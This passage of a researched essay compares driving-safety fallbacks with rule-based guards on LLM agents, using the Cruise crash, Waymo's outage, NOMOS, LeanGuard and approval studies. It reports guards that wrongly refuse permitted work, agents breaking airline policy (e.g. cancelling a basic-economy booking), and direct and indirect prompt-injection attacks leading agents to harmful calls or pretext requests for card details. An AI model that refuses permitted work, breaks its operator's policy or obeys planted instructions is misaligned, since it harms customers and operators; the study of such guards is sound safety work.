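A second Cruise crash shows the danger of the opposite instruction. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had stopped in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

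The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense after a side scrape, when the car can still move and would otherwise block a lane, but it assumes that nobody is in front of the car or underneath it.

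The car had wrongly classified the collision as one of this sort. Exponent found that the car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but neither classified nor tracked them.

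It is harder to establish whether an explicit rule was at fault than most retellings suggest. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US highway safety agency, Cruise said that the software wrongly classified the impact as a lateral collision and commanded a pull-over when it should have kept the car stationary. That has the form of a rule, with a type of collision as the condition and a manoeuvre as the response. But neither the filing nor Koopman's account shows how Cruise had programmed it, and Exponent's public report is heavily redacted in places. The documents establish that Cruise had designed the pull-over response in advance, but not that a hand-written line of code chose it.

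If the pullover was a rule, its condition evaluated to true when it should have been false. A more accurate classifier would have prevented the dragging without any change to the rule. Koopman would change the rule as well. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has unambiguously located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. Under his version, a car that lacked this information would stay still instead of moving on a guess, as Cruise's car did. The wait would have been short, since remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and found the car already pulling over.

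Cruise had faced intense criticism for robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests it chose the pull-over because a car that clears the lane by itself would address that criticism. If he is right, the pull-over was partly a remedy for needless stops, and it made the harm worse when the car missed a real danger.

The crash doesn't favour learned judgement over rules, either. During the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing the robotaxi's lane before the first impact, the robotaxi accelerated by 8 miles per hour because of a machine-learned prediction that she would be out of the way before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take any other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. If a guard had enforced the plain version of that rule, the car would have been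 moving more slowly when she landed in front of it. The guard would also have slowed the car at many crossings where the prediction was right.

Another check worked in a situation that nobody seems to have planned for. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a front wheel spin. The software treated this as a fault in the car's ability to move and stopped the car, without having to identify what was under it. Without this check, the manoeuvre might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

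Cruise's chief executive called the event "extremely rare" and an "edge case". It was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in over five million miles, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. An event that happens once in five million miles would happen about 40 times in the 200 million that Waymo has driven. Its apparent rarity also depends on how broadly it is categorized. Pedestrians are very rarely thrown from one lane into another, but other people's collisions spill into a robotaxi's path more often, and Koopman argues that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of those collisions. NHTSA also used a broader category, investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in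 crosswalks.

### Waymo's cars at unlit signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. California law requires drivers to treat an unlit signal as an all-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars follow this rule and that they passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day.

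The trouble came from a second instruction, under which a car that was unsure about an unlit signal could ask remote staff to confirm its choice before going on. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was newer, and that the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up.

The arrangement depended on requests being rare and arriving separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to ask will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars block the street even if each request is sensible. The fifty-step calculation has the same weakness, because it treats false stops as independent, while a power cut makes them happen together.

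Waymo described the confirmations as a protocol, so people had prescribed them. It didn't say whether a written condition or a learned estimate of uncertainty triggers a car's request for confirmation. The rule about unlit signals fitted the outage well, but too few people were available to answer the requests. The case is therefore better evidence about fallback arrangements than about explicit driving rules.

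### From a written policy to a working check

It is not entirely clear what the rule was in the driving cases, but *NOMOS* reports its rules, the sentences they came from, and how they went wrong.

NOMOS splits a policy document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to a predicate from a fixed list and to the tools that the rule should cover. It does this five times because its answers vary. Ordinary code checks every candidate against the published descriptions of the tools and repairs or rejects the ones that can't work. A majority vote over the five attempts decides among the remaining candidates. The language model was a fairly small open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, and the policies were the airline and retail documents from τ²-bench.

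The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past this step. Exempting those two tools fixed the rule. Among the rules for the airline policy, a requirement to get the customer's confirmation covered eight tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed permission to look up a flight's status. Another candidate rule required authentication, although the airline system has no authentication tool.

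A human clerk who read "authenticate the customer first" would not think it forbade authentication. The policy's author could leave that unsaid, but it had to be explicit in the compiled rule. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%). Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after the vote and the removal of duplicates. When the developers switched off all the checks on a second batch of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

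A rule can run without errors and still misstate the policy it came from. During development, NOMOS compiled a telecom policy that told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. No check of the rule's structure could catch this. The developers found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without any guard had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them (95.9%). The same predicate guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls.

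This replay depends on past traffic. It could not test the airline's rule for issuing travel certificates, because no successful conversation in the records included a call to issue one. Logs contain the least evidence about rare actions, so a backwards rule about one of them could go unnoticed until it affects a customer.

With the finished rules in place, the share of database changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In retail it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). The airline agent made only a third as many changes because the guard blocked 226 attempts, but it completed slightly more tasks than before. In retail the number of changes fell only slightly, so the smaller reduction there is more convincing evidence that the rules selectively blocked violations.

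Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. All three airline violations concerned baggage charges.

NOMOS measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so that the guard was not used to evaluate itself. However, the guard and the hand-written rules shared a mistake. Both treated "basic economy flights cannot be modified" as forbidding any change to such a booking, although the policy lets a passenger keep the same flights and move to a better cabin. The guard refused these upgrades, and the hand-written rules also classed them as violations. The developers noticed only because they had also asked an independent language model to review the refusals and then checked the disputed cases against the policy. Leaving out the upgrades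 that broke no other rule lowers the airline's original violation rate only slightly, from 66.3% to 63.5%.

### How often a refusal is right

Reddy and colleagues audited hand-written gates one at a time. They compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the same task and counted the block as wrong if that solution made the same call. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the agent's success rate when they removed one gate from the full set of five.

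| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Share correct | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Is the baggage change allowed? | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Is this a basic-economy booking? | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

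The same people wrote the cancellation and baggage gates from the same document, and both gates always give the same answer for the same facts. But the cancellation gate was always right, while the baggage gate was almost always wrong. Complexity doesn't obviously explain the difference, because cancellation depends on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken. The baggage clause does seem hard to encode, since NOMOS's last airline violations fell under it too.

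The perfect score warrants some caution. If the 161 refusals were independent, they would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.8% at the 95% confidence level. They came from repeated attempts at the same 50 tasks, so the true uncertainty is larger. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates themselves and tested them on only one set of tasks. The passenger gate shows that a correct refusal does not guarantee a better outcome, although differences of a few points in the last column may be partly due to chance.

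In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) make the general point that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their system uses logical rules to decide which third-party tools an agent may install and what it may do with them. They note that such rules can go wrong because a rule is mistaken, an exception is missing or a fact is incomplete. Cruise's car acted on a false description of the collision, which is close to an incomplete fact, and the baggage gate presumably had a mistaken rule or a missing exception.

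When Ravindran and Deochake added an analysis of each tool's source code to the evidence, their rules detected more hidden behaviour in malicious tools but also blocked more harmless tools, because legitimate tools may also start programs or use the network. In a second test, a version of the policy written in ordinary code classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but it allowed four dangerous sequences after they deleted its rules about combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside service. Both tests are small, and the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules.

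### Words without a settled application

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed badly fitting rules in 1958, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He held that a general word has a core of settled cases and a surrounding penumbra of cases that a person has to decide because the word's meaning doesn't settle them.

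An ambulance that enters the park to reach a patient raises a different problem, because everybody agrees that it is a vehicle. If the rule keeps it out, the drafter forgot an exception, and adding one solves the problem. There is no forgotten exception for roller skates, because the drafter may never have had an opinion about them.

The airline's cabin upgrades are like the ambulance because the policy permits them, the encoded rule omits that permission, and anyone who reads both can see the mistake. The policy's requirement that a customer confirm each change is more like the roller skates. If the agent tells Ana that it will change her flight and add a bag, and she says "yes" once, she may have confirmed both changes or only the first.

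NOMOS counts each confirmation as covering only one change and argues that the wording supports this. The language model that reviewed its verdicts usually accepted one "yes" for everything the agent had announced. On that reading, the same agent behavior without a guard gives a violation rate of 36.8% instead of 66.3% for the airline agent, and 13.6% instead of 30.8% for the retail agent. The guard brings a large improvement on either reading, but the number of violations there are to prevent depends on what counts as a confirmation.

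A program can't leave borderline cases undecided, because its predicate returns true or false for every call. Whoever writes the predicate therefore decides those cases, perhaps without noticing. The program then applies that choice the same way every time, which can make it look as though the policy had required it.

Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same year, thought that even the core depends on what a rule is for. He imagined veterans mounting a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but whether the rule forbids it depends on whether the rule is meant to prevent noise, danger or ugliness. A gate receives a fare class and a date, but not the airline's reasons for using them in its rules. Elluswamy's complaint that human values are hard to write as code applies to guards in these cases. Reddy and colleagues accept this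 limit and restrict their method to policies that a program can decide from the system's records, excluding those that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

### Finding and repairing a bad rule

Defenders of rules reasonably reply that an explicit rule's mistakes can be found and fixed one at a time. The fault in the backwards telecom rule, for example, was one pairing of a predicate with a tool, so the developers could remove that pairing and keep the useful one. Reddy and colleagues could see from their audit that the baggage gate needed revision and the cancellation gate did not. When a network that plans a car's path makes a mistake, nobody can trace it to a single parameter, and retraining may change the network's behaviour elsewhere.

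Cruise's recall shows a similar contrast within one car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* names one fault in one component. The Collision Detection Subsystem may cause the car to pull over when it should stay where it is. The wider weaknesses Koopman describes, such as losing track of a pedestrian whom another car has just hit a few feet away, cannot be summarized as briefly.

The reply works better for false stops than for missed dangers. A refusal leaves a record that names the rule, and an annoyed customer may complain, but a rule that nobody wrote leaves no record. NOMOS could count the 21 retail violations under missing clauses only because the separate set of rules contained those clauses. The developers had added them after an audit found three calls that the set had wrongly passed.

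Repairing a rule that blocks too little can also make it block too much. In an office-messaging test, NOMOS's developers found that one of their rules never took effect, because it checked for a recipient under a name that the messaging tools don't use. They replaced its predicate with a broader one, which took one line in a table. Before the repair, attackers' planted instructions led to a harmful call in 15 of 105 trials, and afterwards in none. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

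Language models have weakened another old objection, that no team could write all the rules. Compiling the airline policy into rules took 40 calls to a model on the developers' own computers, with no outside fees. Agents using these rules succeeded in 47.6% of attempts, compared with 42.8% under 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% under rules that a larger commercial model drafted for $1.02. NOMOS claims only that its rules are not significantly worse than the others, and 50 tasks can't support a stronger claim. The commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including a rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools, so rules drafted by a stronger model still needed checking.

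People still supplied the vocabulary. NOMOS's model chose from 34 predicates that its developers had written for three domains, so it can't express a rule about a fact that none of them tests. Ravindran and Deochake also found that running their rules added almost no overhead, and that the effort went into choosing the terms, defining exceptions and validating the decisions. Drafting rules with a model helps most with rare cases that a policy document already describes. For the airline that logged 1,000 requests, a model could draft rules for all 80 known kinds in an afternoon, but the estimate for the unknown kinds would still be 4%.

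## What happens after a rule refuses an action

A guard that refuses every request its rules don't cover will block both harmful and harmless ones. Whether that is the cautious choice depends on the situation after the refusal.

### Where a car can stop

Engineers have to choose in advance what a car does when its plan fails, because the car keeps moving while the software computes a response. The goal of this fallback is the minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, a driving automation standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the definition at the time: a condition that the driver or the automated system may put the vehicle into to make a crash less likely when a trip can't or shouldn't be finished.

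The definition doesn't specify where the car should stop. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, calls this state a "stable, stopped condition" and gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, which reproduces J3016's notes, describes systems that can stop by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them but need a human to take over when there isn't.

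"Minimal" means the least risk available, which may still be high. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just past a bend, and a lorry approaches at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The lorry driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the lorry needs 25 + 25²/(2 × 5) = 87.5 metres to stop. If the bend hides the car until the lorry is 80 metres away, the lorry hits it at about 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h). Moving to a better place also carries risks, as Cruise's pull-over showed.

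In June 2026 the United Nations adopted common rules for automated driving (UN News, 2026), now listed as UN Regulation No. 185 in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The rules use the term "mitigated" risk condition. According to proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements determine when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the draft regulation's reporting rules, pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a stop in an unsafe place, and that the draft didn't define an unsafe place. The choice of stopping place still rests largely with the manufacturer.

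### A rebooking that stops halfway

A refused tool call usually leaves the records unchanged, and the agent has time to find another action. Even so, refusal can cause problems in at least three kinds of task.

A false stop can do harm when a task has a deadline. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and Ana asks to cancel ten minutes before the end, a false stop may cost her the price of the ticket. It can also do harm when something is already running. If an agent has begun emailing passengers the wrong departure time and a guard refuses the command to stop the mailing, more passengers receive the wrong time every minute.

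The third is a task with several steps. Suppose Ana has a refundable $300 ticket for a morning flight and wants to switch to the evening flight, which costs $340. The agent calls one function to cancel the old ticket and another to buy the new one. The guard allows the cancellation because the fare is refundable, then refuses the purchase because Ana has not confirmed the new price. Both decisions follow the policy, but Ana now has no ticket. If she confirms quickly, the delay hardly matters. If the evening flight sells out first and a morning seat has gone up to $420, she pays $120 more than she originally did for the same flight.

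*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the underlying problem for people who approve such steps, which is that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The request to cancel a refundable ticket contains no sign that a purchase has to follow.

The airline could offer a single function that swaps the flights in one database transaction, so either both changes happen or neither does. This works inside one booking system but not when the trip includes a hotel or another airline. The guard could also check both calls before the first one runs, although the last seat may sell between the check and the purchase. The simplest remedy is often to buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one. If the guard refuses the purchase, Ana keeps her morning flight. If it refuses the cancellation, she has two tickets, and the airline can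 refund one.

These remedies follow the same principle as the safe-distance formula for cars. A guard should allow an action only if permitted actions can still lead from the resulting state to one in which the task can acceptably stop. For a car behind another vehicle, that means standing still without having hit anything, and every gap that the formula accepts leaves enough room to do so. For Ana, it means holding at least one of the two tickets. Buying first ensures that she always does, whereas cancelling first leaves her with no ticket and dependent on a seat that nobody has reserved.

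### What LeanGuard proves

LeanGuard, the program by Sankar and colleagues that checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, offers unusually detailed evidence on refusals, because its developers recorded what the agents did next. Its decision depends on a context

c = (a, o, H)

where a is the proposed call, o is the evidence that the program takes from the live records, and H is the history of earlier events. Besides requiring that a matching event happened at some earlier time, a rule can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, or that it has held continuously since some event.

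The developers defined what such rules mean separately from the code that evaluates them, using a Lean library for temporal logic, the logic of statements about time. They then proved that the code and the definition agree for every possible history. The main theorem follows:

for every policy P and context c, if LeanGuard returns "allow", then c satisfies the formal meaning of P

Lean checks the proof once, when the developers build the policy, so individual calls need no new proof. If the evidence is faithful and no consequential call bypasses the check, the theorem implies that the agent cannot cause any change that the policy denies.

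The proof can't show that the policy is right. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them, and the theorem would still hold if they had got a rule backwards. The proof also doesn't check that a confirmation matches what the customer agreed to in the conversation. LeanGuard proves that an unused confirmation exists for a call, but in the experiments another model produced those confirmations by simulating the customer's screen, and an audit found that some were wrong. One approval did not preserve the customer's payment limit.

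The theorem also judges one call at a time. Ana's halted rebooking satisfies it completely.

LeanGuard does handle one kind of half-finished action. If the connection fails during a payment, the agent can't tell whether the money moved. LeanGuard records each allowed call before it runs, and if the outcome stays unknown, it keeps the record and does not retry automatically. This prevents a second payment, but someone still has to find out whether the first one went through.

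### Why the same guard was cheap on one benchmark and costly on another

On τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 changes that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they made none, because it only runs calls that the policy allows. The more informative result is that the success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run, and to 70.9% when it was also told why.

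The second drop is not statistically significant, but it would mean about 25 fewer completed tasks, about as many as the runs in which the guard prevented a forbidden change. When refusals came with reasons, success fell by 7.9 percentage points in retail tasks but rose by about 2.5 in both airline and telecom tasks. One retail rule, which let the agent modify each order only once, was stricter than the written policy and caused 158 refusals, so it may explain part of the loss.

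The second benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to attack. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction comes in the request to the agent. In an indirect one, an attacker plants it in material that the agent reads. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

| Area | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with the guard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with the guard |
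|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Files and operating system | 22.2% → 3.0% | not tested |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |

The permissions explain most of the difference between the benchmarks. On τ²-bench, one broad permission covered the agent's tools, and further rules set conditions, most of which the agent could meet. For example, if a rule refused an action because the agent had not asked the customer to confirm it, the agent could ask and try again. On DTap, the agent could read the customer's records and public data but not change anything, and it had no way to obtain approval. It therefore could not complete any task that required a trade, and a clearer explanation of the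 refusal would not have helped.

The failures fit this explanation. In 1,918 cases, an agent completed a legitimate task without the guard but failed it with the guard. In 992 of them, the guard first intervened by refusing to register a patient in the medical application. In another 810, it first intervened by refusing some other change that nobody had authorised. These two groups make up 94% of the cases. This problem did not affect telecom because its legitimate tasks rarely required changes.

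The perfect scores against attacks in travel, finance and legal work therefore show little about how the guard would perform in a useful deployment. An airline that let its agent sell tickets would have to let it make some changes, and some attacks might get through as a result. The telecom results are better evidence that a guard can protect an agent without blocking much useful work, though only when the work is mostly looking things up.

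A refusal also doesn't stop the agent from replying. In all 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard, the guard had allowed no call that changed anything, and in 158 it had allowed no call at all. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. The DTap percentages leave out runs that produced no verdict, and there were more of these with the guard (1,832) than without it (1,336). The tests covered seven of the benchmark's 14 areas.

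### Denials, reasons and repairs

Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench by what would have put the call right:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different function, from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different arguments | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
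| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

In about four out of five refusals, then, the agent had a legitimate way to continue, but a bare denial doesn't identify it. After a bare denial, agents repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when LeanGuard named the broken rule and added a hint. This feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of refused actions that the agent later completed after meeting the missing condition from 5.5% to 9.1%.

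That is a real improvement from a low base. Most of these models were small, and a stronger one might use the same hint better. The largest model carried out more refused actions properly when it got reasons (10 versus 3), but its overall success was lower than when it got refusals without reasons. The drop is probably due to chance, because each task ran only once and most of the tasks behind the drop involved no refusal.

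Reddy and colleagues, whose gates also return a reason, saw a larger benefit. Success on airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for gpt-4o-mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% for the newer gpt-5.2, although they ran the second test only once. On the tasks where a gate stopped gpt-4o-mini, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so the agent still failed about two-thirds of them. They didn't test denials without a reason, so their figures don't show how much of the benefit came from the reason and how much from stopping the call.

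LeanGuard can also look for a corrected call itself. The developers list up to 32 edits that would preserve the user's intent, and Lean searches for one that it can prove the policy allows. For instance, if an account has spent 60 of its 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, Lean can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Among the 252 refusals caused by a call's arguments, the search found such an edit for 88 (35%), in a median of two milliseconds.

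These repairs followed a few patterns. In 64, the program sent a refund to the original payment method, and in 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search ran on recorded refusals after the tests, so no agent received a repair. Agents that found the same correction themselves after a refusal completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that can find the correction may simply be better at the task.

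The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that Ana would accept it. That judgement comes from the developers' list of edits. She may have wanted to use up an expiring certificate and keep her money. It is safest for the agent to suggest a proved repair to the customer before making it, at least when the edit changes who pays or how much.

### Questions to a person

Many systems pass doubtful actions to a human, but evidence from 2026 suggests that people often approve actions they should refuse.

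Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one ordinary prompt replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

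Anthropic had an interest in a poor result for humans because it was arguing for a replacement, a trained classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing to lose in the artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files, but the setting alone would not easily explain the decline over a session.

People outside the software industry did better, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action individually allowed 40% of these unrequested actions, and those who saw only the actions that a model had escalated allowed 46%. A third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending,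 sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Some of those approvals may have been sincere. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested but harmless action. It is harder to explain why 74% of those asked in the third group let it read private messages, compared with 35% in the first. Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the evidence for differences between groups is weaker than the evidence that all the groups approved a good deal of overreach.

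*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 real-world reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 31 of those, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that such behaviour shouldn't be interpreted as trust, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

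Refusals prevent less harm when people can override them. In the earlier example of 100,000 steps, a guard stopped 190 harmful actions and 998 acceptable ones. If it turned all 1,188 refusals into questions and people caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions, about 164 of the 190 harmful actions would go ahead. People might check a question that names a broken rule more carefully than Anthropic's testers checked a routine prompt, but nobody in these studies measured that.

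Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of individual commands, although a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user spotted a danger, since users often want a different approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan. For Ana's rebooking, the airline could ask her whether to swap the morning flight for the evening one at an extra $40. She can judge that swap, and her answer would cover both calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo an action.

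### Which default is safer

Refusing a single call to a booking function is a better default than any available to a moving car, because it leaves the records unchanged and the agent or customer can then supply whatever was missing. This advantage holds if the refusal comes before the first irreversible step, waiting does little harm, and the agent has a permitted way to continue or hand the task over.

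Outside those conditions, the car has the more dependable fallback. Braking reduces the speed of an impact whatever the obstacle is, and engineers can calculate how much room it needs. The nearest general equivalent for an agent is shutting down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the coding agent receives a reason for each blocked action and may try another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there, the program ends. Shutting down is reasonable for an agent editing a copy of some code, but it would leave Ana without a ticket if the agent had cancelled her morning flight and not yet bought the evening one.

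A general command to undo everything wouldn't be safe either, because the morning seat may be gone and a sent email can't be taken back. For tasks like these, somebody has to work out an acceptable stopping state and how to reach it from each step. That is a planner's job, so this part of a rule layer has the long-tail problem that simple refusals avoid.

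## Whether better models make explicit rules unnecessary

Even simple refusals could become unnecessary. If a model reliably followed the airline's policy, a separate check would have almost no violations to catch, and it would still sometimes block allowed actions by mistake.

### The bitter lesson applied to a written policy

The best-known reason to expect better models to make explicit rules unnecessary comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving as computation grows.

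The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Applied to agents, the argument runs as follows.

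1. Hand-built knowledge loses to learning as computation grows.
2. A rule layer is hand-built knowledge about a policy.
3. A language model can read the policy itself, including exceptions that the rule writer missed, and models keep improving.
4. So a model that understands the policy will come to follow it better than any rules that encode it.

The third premise has some support. The rules in NOMOS were refusing permitted cabin upgrades, and its developers discovered this only because a language model had reviewed the refusals.

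The second premise is weaker, because Sutton's examples concern knowledge of how to do something well, such as which chess positions are strong. The airline chose its ban on cancelling non-refundable tickets and could change it at any time, so the ban is not a theory that a learner could improve on. Chess involves both kinds of knowledge. Search replaced human advice about strategy, but the program still needed the rules for legal moves, which people supplied.

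Sutton's history therefore gives a reason to expect models to become better than hand-written code at interpreting a policy, especially in unusual cases. How often they misinterpret it determines whether they can also be trusted to act on their interpretation without a check.

### How well models follow the airline's policy

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, regularly runs the airline tasks from τ²-bench. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results for 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by then a year old, had the best score, 80.0%. Of the 141 entries, 39 scored between 75% and 80%. One of them, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 75.8% at less than a cent per task, while GPT-5.1 cost 39 cents. Above about 75%, spending more seems to improve scores only a little.

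A failed task isn't always a policy violation, so the best models don't necessarily break the policy in a fifth of tasks. The scoring program compares the final database with a reference and searches the agent's messages for required text, so an agent that correctly reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails if the required text is "23553". The simulated customer is also a language model, and it sometimes ends the conversation too early. Other flaws inflate scores. When the right response is to refuse, any agent that changes nothing passes, even one that ignored the customer. OpenRouter uses the benchmark mainly to compare the companies that host a model, not to rank models.

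An average also doesn't show how consistent a model is. In one run, gpt-4o-mini cancelled a basic-economy reservation against policy and promised a $208 refund, but in another it refused the same request. Reddy and colleagues found that the model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts but completed only 8.0% of tasks on all five attempts.

OpenRouter's figures for the newest models don't show whether a model fails the same tasks each time. OpenRouter reports how much a model's score varies between whole runs, usually by one to three percentage points. A model that scores 80% might always pass the same 80% of tasks, or it might have an 80% chance on every task, in which case it would pass a given task five times in a row only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. The airline could find the failing tasks and give them to human staff in the first case, but in the second, any task might fail on any day.

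The gates' refusals are a more direct measure, because each one marks an attempted change that a rule forbids. When Reddy and colleagues tested gpt-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025, the gates refused at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, across 18 of the 50 tasks. Some of those refusals may have been wrong, given how badly the baggage gate did with the smaller model. The 10.4-point gain in success is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8.

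Size alone does not make a model comply with policy. *NOMOS* reports that without a guard, Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with 70 billion parameters, broke the encoded airline policy in 86.9% of the changes it made, compared with 66.3% for the newer model with 26 billion. The rules also made the smaller model more consistent, raising its success rate over five straight attempts from 51% to 67% of its single-attempt rate. The tests did not include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may break the policy much less often.

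### When a rule does more harm than good

Suppose that models do keep improving. Let *p* be the share of an agent's proposed actions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that a rule catches, and *f* the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly refuses. If a harmful action costs *H* and a false stop costs *K*, the rule is worth having when

p c H > (1 − p) f K

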